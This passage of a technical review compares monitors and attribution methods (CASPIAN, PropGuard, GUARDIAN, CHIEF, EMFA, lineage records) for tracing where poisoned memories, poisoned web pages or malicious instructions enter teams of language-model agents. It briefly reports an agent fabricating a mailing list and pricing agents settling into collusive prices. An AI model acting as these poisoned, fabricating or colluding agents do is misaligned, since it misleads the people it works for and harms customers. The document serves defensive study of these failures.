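CASPIAN's own scores suggest that at least some of its teams were larger. The mean reciprocal rank gives a cascade a score of 1 if CASPIAN ranks the true origin first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages these scores. For ACIArena with AutoGen, CASPIAN ranked the true origin first in 83.2% of cascades. In a team of two, the true origin would be second in the rest, so the mean would be 0.832 + 0.168/2, or 0.916. The reported 0.872 is slightly too low even for a team of four. By the same reasoning, the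 amplifier scores for TAMAS with AutoGen would require at least six agents in some runs. An orchestrator and an agent that represents the user may have joined the four specialists, or CASPIAN's ranking may have left some agents out, which would also lower the scores.

With six agents, a random guess has a 17% chance of finding a single origin. An informed guess can do much better because the benchmark attacks tend to enter at predictable places. Two of the six attack types in TAMAS, which account for 100 of its 300 attacks, put the malicious text in the user's request, so the first agent to read the request is the origin under the labelling rule. Another 100 attacks involve agents that collude with or contradict one another, and Venkatesh and colleagues accept any valid origin as correct when there are several.

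A monitor that always named the first agent to read the user's request would be right in all 100 attacks of the first kind. If the other attacks were spread evenly across agents, and the colluding and contradicting attacks involved two agents each, it would be right in about 50% of all TAMAS attacks with six agents and 58% with four. The figure for successful attacks alone could differ. CASPIAN's 74% to 86% is clearly better, but its margin over this baseline is much smaller than its margin over random guessing.

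Venkatesh and colleagues compared how well CASPIAN and other monitors detect cascades, but they did not compare CASPIAN with any simple rule for naming the origin. A fairer test would also include the rule of naming the earliest adopter.

### When does a busy hub outrank a quiet entry point?

The origin rule adds up all of an agent's influence at onset, whatever the topic. Suppose E reads a poisoned web page and passes a false claim to D, with an influence of 0.9. In the same turn, B sends ordinary task updates to A, C and D, with an influence of 0.4 on each. B's total is 1.2, so the rule would pick B over E, although B hasn't received the claim yet.

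CASPIAN reduces this problem by adjusting the matrix for each agent's number of links. How much this helps depends on the formula. A common one divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two agents' link counts. In the example, this would put E ahead, but only by 0.64 to 0.63.

The same formula would not help in a star. Every link joins the manager to a worker, so all the entries shrink by the same factor. Suppose one of nine workers passes an item to the manager with an influence of 0.9, and the manager influences each worker by 0.2. The manager's total is still twice the worker's after the adjustment.

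The onset test may make such mistakes more likely. An agent that passes an item to one teammate hardly changes the matrix, so the test may not detect the cascade until a well-connected agent repeats the item to everyone. The origin rule then uses the turn in which that agent was most active. One remedy, which the published rule does not include, would be to compare each agent with its own usual level of influence. If B's total is about 1.2 in every turn and E's rises above its usual 0.1, only E has done something unusual.

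CASPIAN's errors on ACIArena fit this explanation. The mean reciprocal rank implies that when CASPIAN's first choice was wrong, the true origin typically ranked about fourth on ACIArena and about third on TAMAS. In a team of four to six, fourth place is in the lower half, where a quiet entry point would be. If an investigator clears CASPIAN's first choice, the second is therefore not necessarily the next best suspect. Rumour centrality's wrong guesses are more useful, because they tend to be agents that adopted the message early.

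The benchmarks cannot show how often CASPIAN mistakes a hub for the origin, because the hub is the origin in many of their attacks. In a centrally managed team, a malicious user request goes straight to the orchestrator, which is the hub, so a rule that favours hubs names the right agent. To measure how often the mistake occurs, we would need accuracy figures for attacks that enter through a worker with few links.

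### Are messages enough?

Venkatesh and colleagues also ran CASPIAN with only some of its channels. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.806 with messages only, 0.883 with messages, memory and tools, and 0.906 with all four channels. With messages only, CASPIAN detected 61% of attacks within five turns, compared with 74% with all four channels.

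This is good evidence that memory and tool logs help detect a cascade, but only weak evidence that they help find its source, because the test did not measure how often CASPIAN named the right origin with fewer channels. Messages alone could be enough to name the origin of the cascades they reveal. But without the other channels, accuracy in naming the origin could also fall more than detection did, because an item that entered through a tool or a memory file may not appear in any message until a second agent repeats it.

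Conditioning on each receiver's history made about as much difference as the extra channels. Without it, the AUROC was 0.797.

### PropGuard's search for the first harmful state

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied the lying witnesses) relies on what agents wrote rather than on how much influence they had. It draws a graph with a separate point for each agent in each round. One kind of link joins an agent's state in one round to its state in the next. Another joins a sender's state to the next-round state of an agent that used the sender's message.

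PropGuard uses a small neural network to give each state a risk score between 0 and 1, based only on the agents' responses. A language model called the inspector then explores the graph from each of the three highest-scoring states. It receives the nearby states in full, including their messages, memory and tool results. At each step, it either adds a neighbouring state to the suspicious set or stops. Yan, Zhang and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks, rewarding it for selecting the states that the attack had affected.

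A second language model then judges whether each suspicious state is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. Knowing where the harm came from can direct an investigator to the external input. The sources are the harmful states with no harmful predecessor. PropGuard corrects the sources and reruns everything that depended on them.

This rule puts busy hubs at no special disadvantage, because an agent's state counts as a source only if nothing harmful led to it. But a single wrong judgement can make PropGuard name the wrong agent. Suppose D passes the false claim to E and B in the five-agent team. If the model classifies D's state as harmless, E and B appear to have no harmful predecessor, so PropGuard names both. If the model instead classifies an earlier, harmless message from B to D as harmful, PropGuard names B instead of D.

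### Three poisoned memories among eight agents

One of PropGuard's two published cases shows how the search can recover from a bad start. Eight agents had to decide whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, which they are. Agents 0, 4 and 6 had false passages in their memories and answered "no". The other five answered "yes" in the first round. In the second round, agents 2 and 3 switched to "no", which gave the false answer a five-to-three majority. The third round ended with the same vote.

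The three highest risk scores went to honest agents in the last round, and two of these, agents 5 and 7, had given the correct answer every time. Starting from these scores, the inspector marked 20 of the 24 states as suspicious. The second model reduced these to 16, although only 13 states contained the false answer. PropGuard's final list of candidate sources contained the three attackers and agent 2.

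Four agents picked at random would include all three attackers only 7% of the time, so this result is much better than guessing. Naming every agent that gave the false answer in the first round would have been more accurate still, identifying exactly the three attackers without any search. Agent 2 adopted the false answer a round later, after agent 6 had a chance to message it.

That shortcut works because all the attackers were active from the start. It would fail if an agent read a poisoned document in a later round, or if honest agents made mistakes in the first round. The message routes also help rule out sources. Agent 0 had a poisoned memory but could not send messages, so it can't have caused another agent's error.

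The experiment also made poisoned memories unusually easy to recognise. Both language models are told that an agent may be poisoned if its memory contains passages beyond the task itself, and the second is also told that a clean memory contains only the task. This clue would be useless in a working team, where every agent's memory is full of notes and retrieved documents.

In the other published case, three of eight agents received malicious instructions to argue for a wrong answer to a logic question. This time the attackers had the three highest risk scores, and PropGuard named exactly those three agents.

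### Does PropGuard have an overall score for finding sources?

Yan, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted sources with the true ones across all their types of attack. They measured recall (the share of true sources that PropGuard listed), accuracy, and the F1 score, which also falls when PropGuard lists false sources. They published the results as a chart without the numbers, but they describe recall as consistently high and the F1 score as reasonable. This suggests that PropGuard's lists often included agents that were not sources, as the one above did.

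The accuracy score means little on its own. In a run with 24 states and three sources, a monitor that names no source still labels 21 of the states correctly, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

The main results measure how well PropGuard protects a team. In randomly connected teams with poisoned memories, for example, it cut the share of compromised agents from 45.7% to 7.7%. This doesn't require precise source tracing, because PropGuard reruns every state that depended on its candidates. It can still repair the team when several candidates are innocent, as long as the attackers are also on the list. Deciding which agent to remove requires more precise tracing.

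### GUARDIAN looks for the odd one out

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also represents a team as a graph of agents by round. A neural network compresses the agents' responses and links, then reconstructs them. Agents whose responses and links it reconstructs poorly count as anomalous, and GUARDIAN removes the most anomalous one in each round.

When the researchers corrupted one random agent in the first round, GUARDIAN's detection rate ranged from 72% on biographies to 93% on fact-checking. Most of these tests used four agents. However, a removal counts as correct if the agent was wrong in that round, even if it had picked up the error from another agent. The rate also gives more weight to early rounds. Between 8% and 22% of the agents GUARDIAN flagged in these attacks were false alarms.

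These scores measure how well monitors find affected agents, which gets easier as an error spreads. If three of four agents are wrong, a random choice picks an affected agent 75% of the time but the source only 25% of the time. A method that looks for unusual responses could also flag the last honest agent once the others agree on a false claim.

### What each monitor needs

| | CASPIAN | PropGuard | GUARDIAN |
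|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Messages, memory reads and writes, tool calls and running data, by turn | Every agent's messages, memory, tool results and response, by round | Every agent's response and whose responses it read, by round |
| Training | None | Simulated attacks whose spread is known | Earlier rounds of similar tasks, without labels |
| What it names | The agent with the strongest outgoing influence at onset | Harmful states with no harmful predecessor | The most anomalous agent in each round |
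| Agents per team | Probably six or more in some runs | Eight in both published cases | Three to seven, mostly four |
| Score for naming the source | 72.8% to 86.0% of successful cascades | A chart without numbers | None |

GUARDIAN needs the least data but isn't designed to name a source. PropGuard needs the most, because it has to store the full contents of every agent's memory in every round. CASPIAN can work with compact summaries of events, and it added less than 1% to the running time of each turn. For an operator who already logs memory and tool use, CASPIAN needs the fewest extra resources to identify a first suspect.

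None of the three needs synchronised clocks, as long as the order of turns or rounds is correct. This suits teams whose agents take strict turns. If agents run concurrently, someone first has to decide which events belong to the same turn, and that decision can change which agent appears to have acted first.

The experiments testing how well CASPIAN and PropGuard name sources all used planted attacks, so they don't show whether either monitor could trace an unintentional error, such as Sonnet 4.5's misreading of the charity's refusal. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. The paper found that methods for tracing poisoned text did poorly on ordinary failures in agent teams, where subtle reasoning errors leave no obvious sign.

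## Does reading the messages or recording their lineage work better than timing?

Failure attribution deals with such ordinary failures by searching what the agents wrote for the mistake that ruined the task. A lineage record lists which earlier messages, documents and memory items went into each output, so an investigator can look up where a claim came from instead of inferring it. Both can answer questions that timing cannot. But methods that use logs miss the right step about half the time on short logs and most of the time on long ones, and a single gap in a lineage record can lead an investigator to the wrong agent.

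### The mistake that ruined the task

Failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The first agent to send faulty information may not be the one that made this error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, describe a team that had to find the missing character in a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The right answer was a backtick. At step 8, a web-search agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The manager passed them on unchecked at step 9. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution from these definitions, and the team answered "k".

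Tracing the faulty information would lead to the web-searching agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues put the decisive error at step 12, because a language model judged that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem, whereas correcting step 12 would have helped most. They did not rerun the team with complete definitions, which might have left the third agent with no gap to fill. The choice of step still affects the repair, since an error at step 8 calls for a better search tool and an error at step 12 calls for an agent that admits when it lacks information. Timing would not have revealed step 12, since an agent can send an invented answer as quickly as a correct one.

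### How often do current methods find it?

Zhang and colleagues proposed failure attribution in 2025 and introduced its standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and average about 52 steps. The other 126 come from teams designed by an algorithm and average about nine steps.

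In the simplest of the original methods, a language model reads the whole log and names the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it occurred. On the long logs, it named the right agent in 48% of cases but the right step in only 5%. On the short logs, it named the right agent in 60% of cases and the right step in 16%, while picking a step at random would have been right 19% of the time.

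Three methods from 2026 first work out how the steps depend on one another. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced CHIEF, which splits a log into subtasks and links steps that reuse the same data. A language model writes success criteria for each subtask, and CHIEF searches for subtasks, then agents, then steps that violate those criteria. If a faulty step had faulty inputs, CHIEF moves the blame upstream. It also rules out any error that the agents later corrected.

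DCFA, from September, links an earlier step to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier step was enough to cause it. A language model judges both conditions. DCFA then applies hypothetical corrections to the steps in order and scores how much closer each correction brings the result to the right answer.

EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October), starts where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information each step used. It then goes forward and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful attempt. Each search proposes at most two candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have rescued the task.

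These are the percentages of logs in which each method named the right agent or step:

| Method | Has the task's correct answer? | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log in one prompt (2025) | No | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| FAMAS, repeated reruns (2025) | Yes | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
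| CHIEF | No | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| CHIEF | Yes | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| DCFA, best of six models | Yes | – | 24.1 | – | 53.2 |
| EMFA | No | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Methods have improved since 2025, but the differences between the newest ones are small. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long logs is two logs out of 58. CHIEF also draws on worked examples from the two datasets that supplied the benchmark's tasks, although it leaves out the task under investigation. EMFA's best scores came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models might do better, but with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMFA found the right step in only 25% of the long logs.

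CHIEF, DCFA and EMFA all use a language model to predict what a correction would have changed. FAMAS instead runs the task again many times and compares the runs statistically. It found the right step in more of the long logs than any other method, but it did much worse on the short ones. It also used about 432,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per long log, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

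### Is there only one right answer?

Who&When accepts one step per log as correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree on such answers. Three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked the remaining 56%. Many disagreements were about strategy. If one expert thinks the team should have searched the web first and another thinks it could have started by writing code, they will place the mistake at different steps.

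The results from In and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that earlier low scores reflect flawed benchmarks, not weak models. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two who agreed on the earliest mistake could still disagree about later ones. The models also fell well short on long logs even when several answers counted. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' ranking of steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different developers raised the score on the long logs to 0.50, so it makes sense to ask several models and compare their lists.

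Finding the source of a cascade is a more factual task than attributing a failure. Two experts who disagree about the team's strategy can still agree on which message first contained a claim. Failure-attribution benchmarks do not measure how well a model finds that message, so models' low scores on them may understate how useful reading the messages is for finding a source.

### What a lineage record must hold

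A message log shows that A received a message from B, but not what A had in its context when it wrote its next output. A lineage record adds this by giving each output an identifier, the name of the agent that wrote it, and a list of parents, which are the messages, document versions and memory items that were in the agent's context. Every version of a shared document needs its own identifier and parents, and every read needs an entry, including reads that the software performs automatically.

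*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends logging much the same things. It adds that each running copy of a model needs its own permanent identifier. Otherwise an investigator could trace a claim to "the coding agent" without knowing which of 20 identical coding agents wrote it.

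Take the five-agent team with the shared store again, and number its messages m1 to m7 in the order of sending. Call the two versions of the document v1 and v2. Three entries are enough to trace the claim that A sent to B:

```
m7   A → B              parents: m4, v2
m4   B → A              parents: m2, v1
v2   automatic import   parents: web page
```

The investigator opens the parents of m7 and finds the claim in v2 but not in m4. The only parent of v2 is the web page, which also contains the claim, so the trace ends there. In general, the investigator moves from an output that contains the claim to a parent that also contains it, and stops when no parent does. If two parents contain the claim, the trace splits and may end at two sources.

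This took three readings and no estimate of delays or transmission probabilities. The clocks did not matter either.

### A safeguard built on lineage

Xie and colleagues used a lineage graph to stop false claims while a team of agents is working. Their safeguard intercepts every message between agents, and a language model splits it into single claims. The graph stores each claim with its source and time, and links it to claims it supports or contradicts. A smaller model then compares new claims with those the graph lists as confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass, while those that contradict them go back to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message.

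The remaining claims are uncertain, and the operator chooses how to treat them. The fastest setting forwards them with a warning. The balanced setting checks them only if they come from an agent that many others depend on, such as one that summarises the team's work. The strict setting checks them all.

In tests on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, the final output was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting, 93% with the balanced one and 94% with the strict one, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. These averages include runs with a bare false claim, which rarely spread even without protection. Averaging only the two persuasive versions of the claim gives 86%, 90% and 93%, against 6% for self-review. The lowest result for any of the three settings was 58%, for the fastest one in LangGraph against a claim worded as company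 policy.

Other safeguards also kept the claim out of most final outputs, but mainly by stopping the work. One that checks whole messages produced a clean output in 79% of runs but a clean and usable one in only 11%, compared with 93% for the strict lineage setting. The strict setting needed about 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds per usable result, while the fastest lineage setting needed 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds, and self-review needed 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds.

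These figures measure how well the safeguard contains a claim, not how well it finds the source. The protection also depends on blocking. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off the blocking, only 3% of final outputs were clean, compared with 2% without any safeguard. They describe how an auditor could rebuild the graph from old logs and look for the agent that introduced a claim, but they did not measure how often this finds the right agent.

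### Where lineage breaks

A graph of claims works only if the method that builds it can match a reworded claim to the original. Otherwise, the reworded claim enters the graph as a new one, and the agent that reworded it looks like the source. Xie and colleagues tested several ways of deciding whether one claim follows from another, mostly on statements from real team logs. Comparing the words alone gave the right answer in 12% of cases. Their default small model was right in 71%, but the published percentages imply that it recognised fewer than 60% of the claims that did follow from the evidence. GPT-4o-mini recognised more of them but also accepted 20.5% of the claims that did not follow.

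A list of parents copes better with rewording, because the investigator only has to read the few items it names. Its weakness is that a parent can be missing, as the AI Village's invented mailing list shows. Reid and colleagues point out that belief in the mailing list spread from agent to agent through the shared file system, without any message. They suggest tagging every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Such a tag would have shown that Sonnet 3.7 had created the empty file itself rather than found it.

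If the link between an output and its parent is missing from the record, a trace stops too early, at an agent that only passed the claim on. If 5% of links are missing at random, a trace along five links reaches the true source only 77% of the time. In the other cases, the agent where the trace stops appears to have made up the claim, and nothing in the record shows that a link is missing.

Traces also stop at the border between organisations. Each organisation logs its own agents, and nobody can join the logs unless both sides use the same identifiers. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to its account but does not prove the account is true. Even within one organisation, if agents share a login, it can be impossible to tell on whose behalf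 one of them acted.

A more fundamental problem is that an agent may not have used everything in its context. In a group chat, the context usually includes all the earlier posts, so the record lists all of them as parents of each new post. The record then adds little to what the order of the posts shows. An investigator can test whether an agent relied on a claim by deleting it from the saved context and generating the output again several times. If A makes the same claim in nearly every rerun without v2, v2 was probably not the reason. Each rerun regenerates only one output, so this takes much less compute than running the whole task again.

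### Harm with no decisive step

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways attribution can fail. In a traceability failure, the record of what happened is incomplete or scattered. In a classification failure, the record is complete, but it is hard to tell which step was decisive. In diffuse causation, no step was decisive, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

They think better record-keeping can solve the first two problems. This is doubtful for classification, since In and colleagues gave their experts complete logs and the experts still disagreed.

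Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of diffuse causation. Several shops sell the same goods on an online marketplace, and each uses an agent to set prices that maximise its profit margin. Each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although no agent told another to raise them. Correcting any single price change would make almost no difference, so there is no decisive error. Reid and colleagues argue that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together, and they recommend deciding in advance which people will be accountable.

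Most attribution methods cannot give that answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), notes that most of them still assume a single cause with a single effect. DCFA's definition makes this assumption harder to notice. If no single correction would make the task succeed, DCFA selects the step whose correction would help most, even when many steps contributed equally.

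Diffuse harm of this kind has no source either, because no single item spread. But a cascade can have sources and still lack a decisive error. Suppose B and E each find the same false claim on the web, and either one alone would have misled the team. Correcting only one agent would leave the other's claim in place, so neither error is decisive. A lineage record would show both entry points, which the investigator needs to repair the team, while a search for the decisive error might find nothing.

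### Narrowing with timing, deciding by reading

Timing and message content make up for each other's weaknesses. The five-agent team's message log left B and D tied as possible sources, assuming the claim entered once and travelled only in messages. Reading B's message to D at 22 seconds breaks the tie. If it contains the claim, B is the source, because nobody had written to B before then. If it does not, D is the source, because D received no other message before passing the claim to E.

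In a large team, narrowing the search first can save a lot of reading. Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes per log, and the logs averaged 33 steps. At that rate, one person would need nearly 160 hours for a log of 10,000 messages. If timing and routes narrowed the log to the most suspicious 1% of messages, that person would need about an hour and a half.

Narrowing the search should help language models too, because they do worse on long logs. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, the original Who&When methods found the right step in around 15% of logs with ten steps and in almost none with close to 100. EMFA provides some evidence that narrowing helps. It found the decisive step in 33% of the long logs and 50% of the short ones when it traced how information had flowed, compared with 19% and 29% when a language model chose the candidates directly.

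Narrowing the candidates can also remove the true source before anyone reads its messages. An investigator should exclude a candidate only on firm grounds, such as when a complete log contains no time-respecting path from that candidate to the other adopters. Probabilities based on delays are better used to decide what to read first.

Timing can also expose gaps in a lineage record. Suppose the record shows A introducing a claim with no parent, four seconds after a teammate wrote the same claim to a shared file. A may have made it up independently, but if the claim is unusual, A more likely read the file without the read being recorded.

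Reading the messages can show where a claim entered, but testing whether correcting it would have saved the task requires reruns. A single successful rerun is weak evidence because agents behave differently each time. If a team succeeds in 30% of reruns without any correction, three reruns with a correction that has no effect will still include at least one success 66% of the time. The investigator therefore has to compare several corrected reruns with several uncorrected ones. With ten reruns per correction, testing all 50 steps of a log would take 500 reruns, while testing five candidate steps would take 50.

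None of the methods above uses this full combination. CHIEF, DCFA and EMFA combine the content of messages with the order of steps, but they do not use delays or rerun the task. DCFA comes closest to a formal combination, because it requires both the right order and a judgement about content before it links two steps. FAMAS reruns tasks but does not use timing to choose what to test. PropGuard also reads content along message routes, but its only timing information is the order of rounds. Qi and colleagues sort attribution methods into those that learn from data, those that apply constraints and those that infer causes. They have no category for methods based on message times.

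Who&When could not provide a proper test because only one agent acts at each step, and the gaps between steps mostly reflect how long each agent took. A proper test would need agents that work at the same time, precise message timestamps, a known entry point for the false claim, and saved states from which researchers can restart the team.
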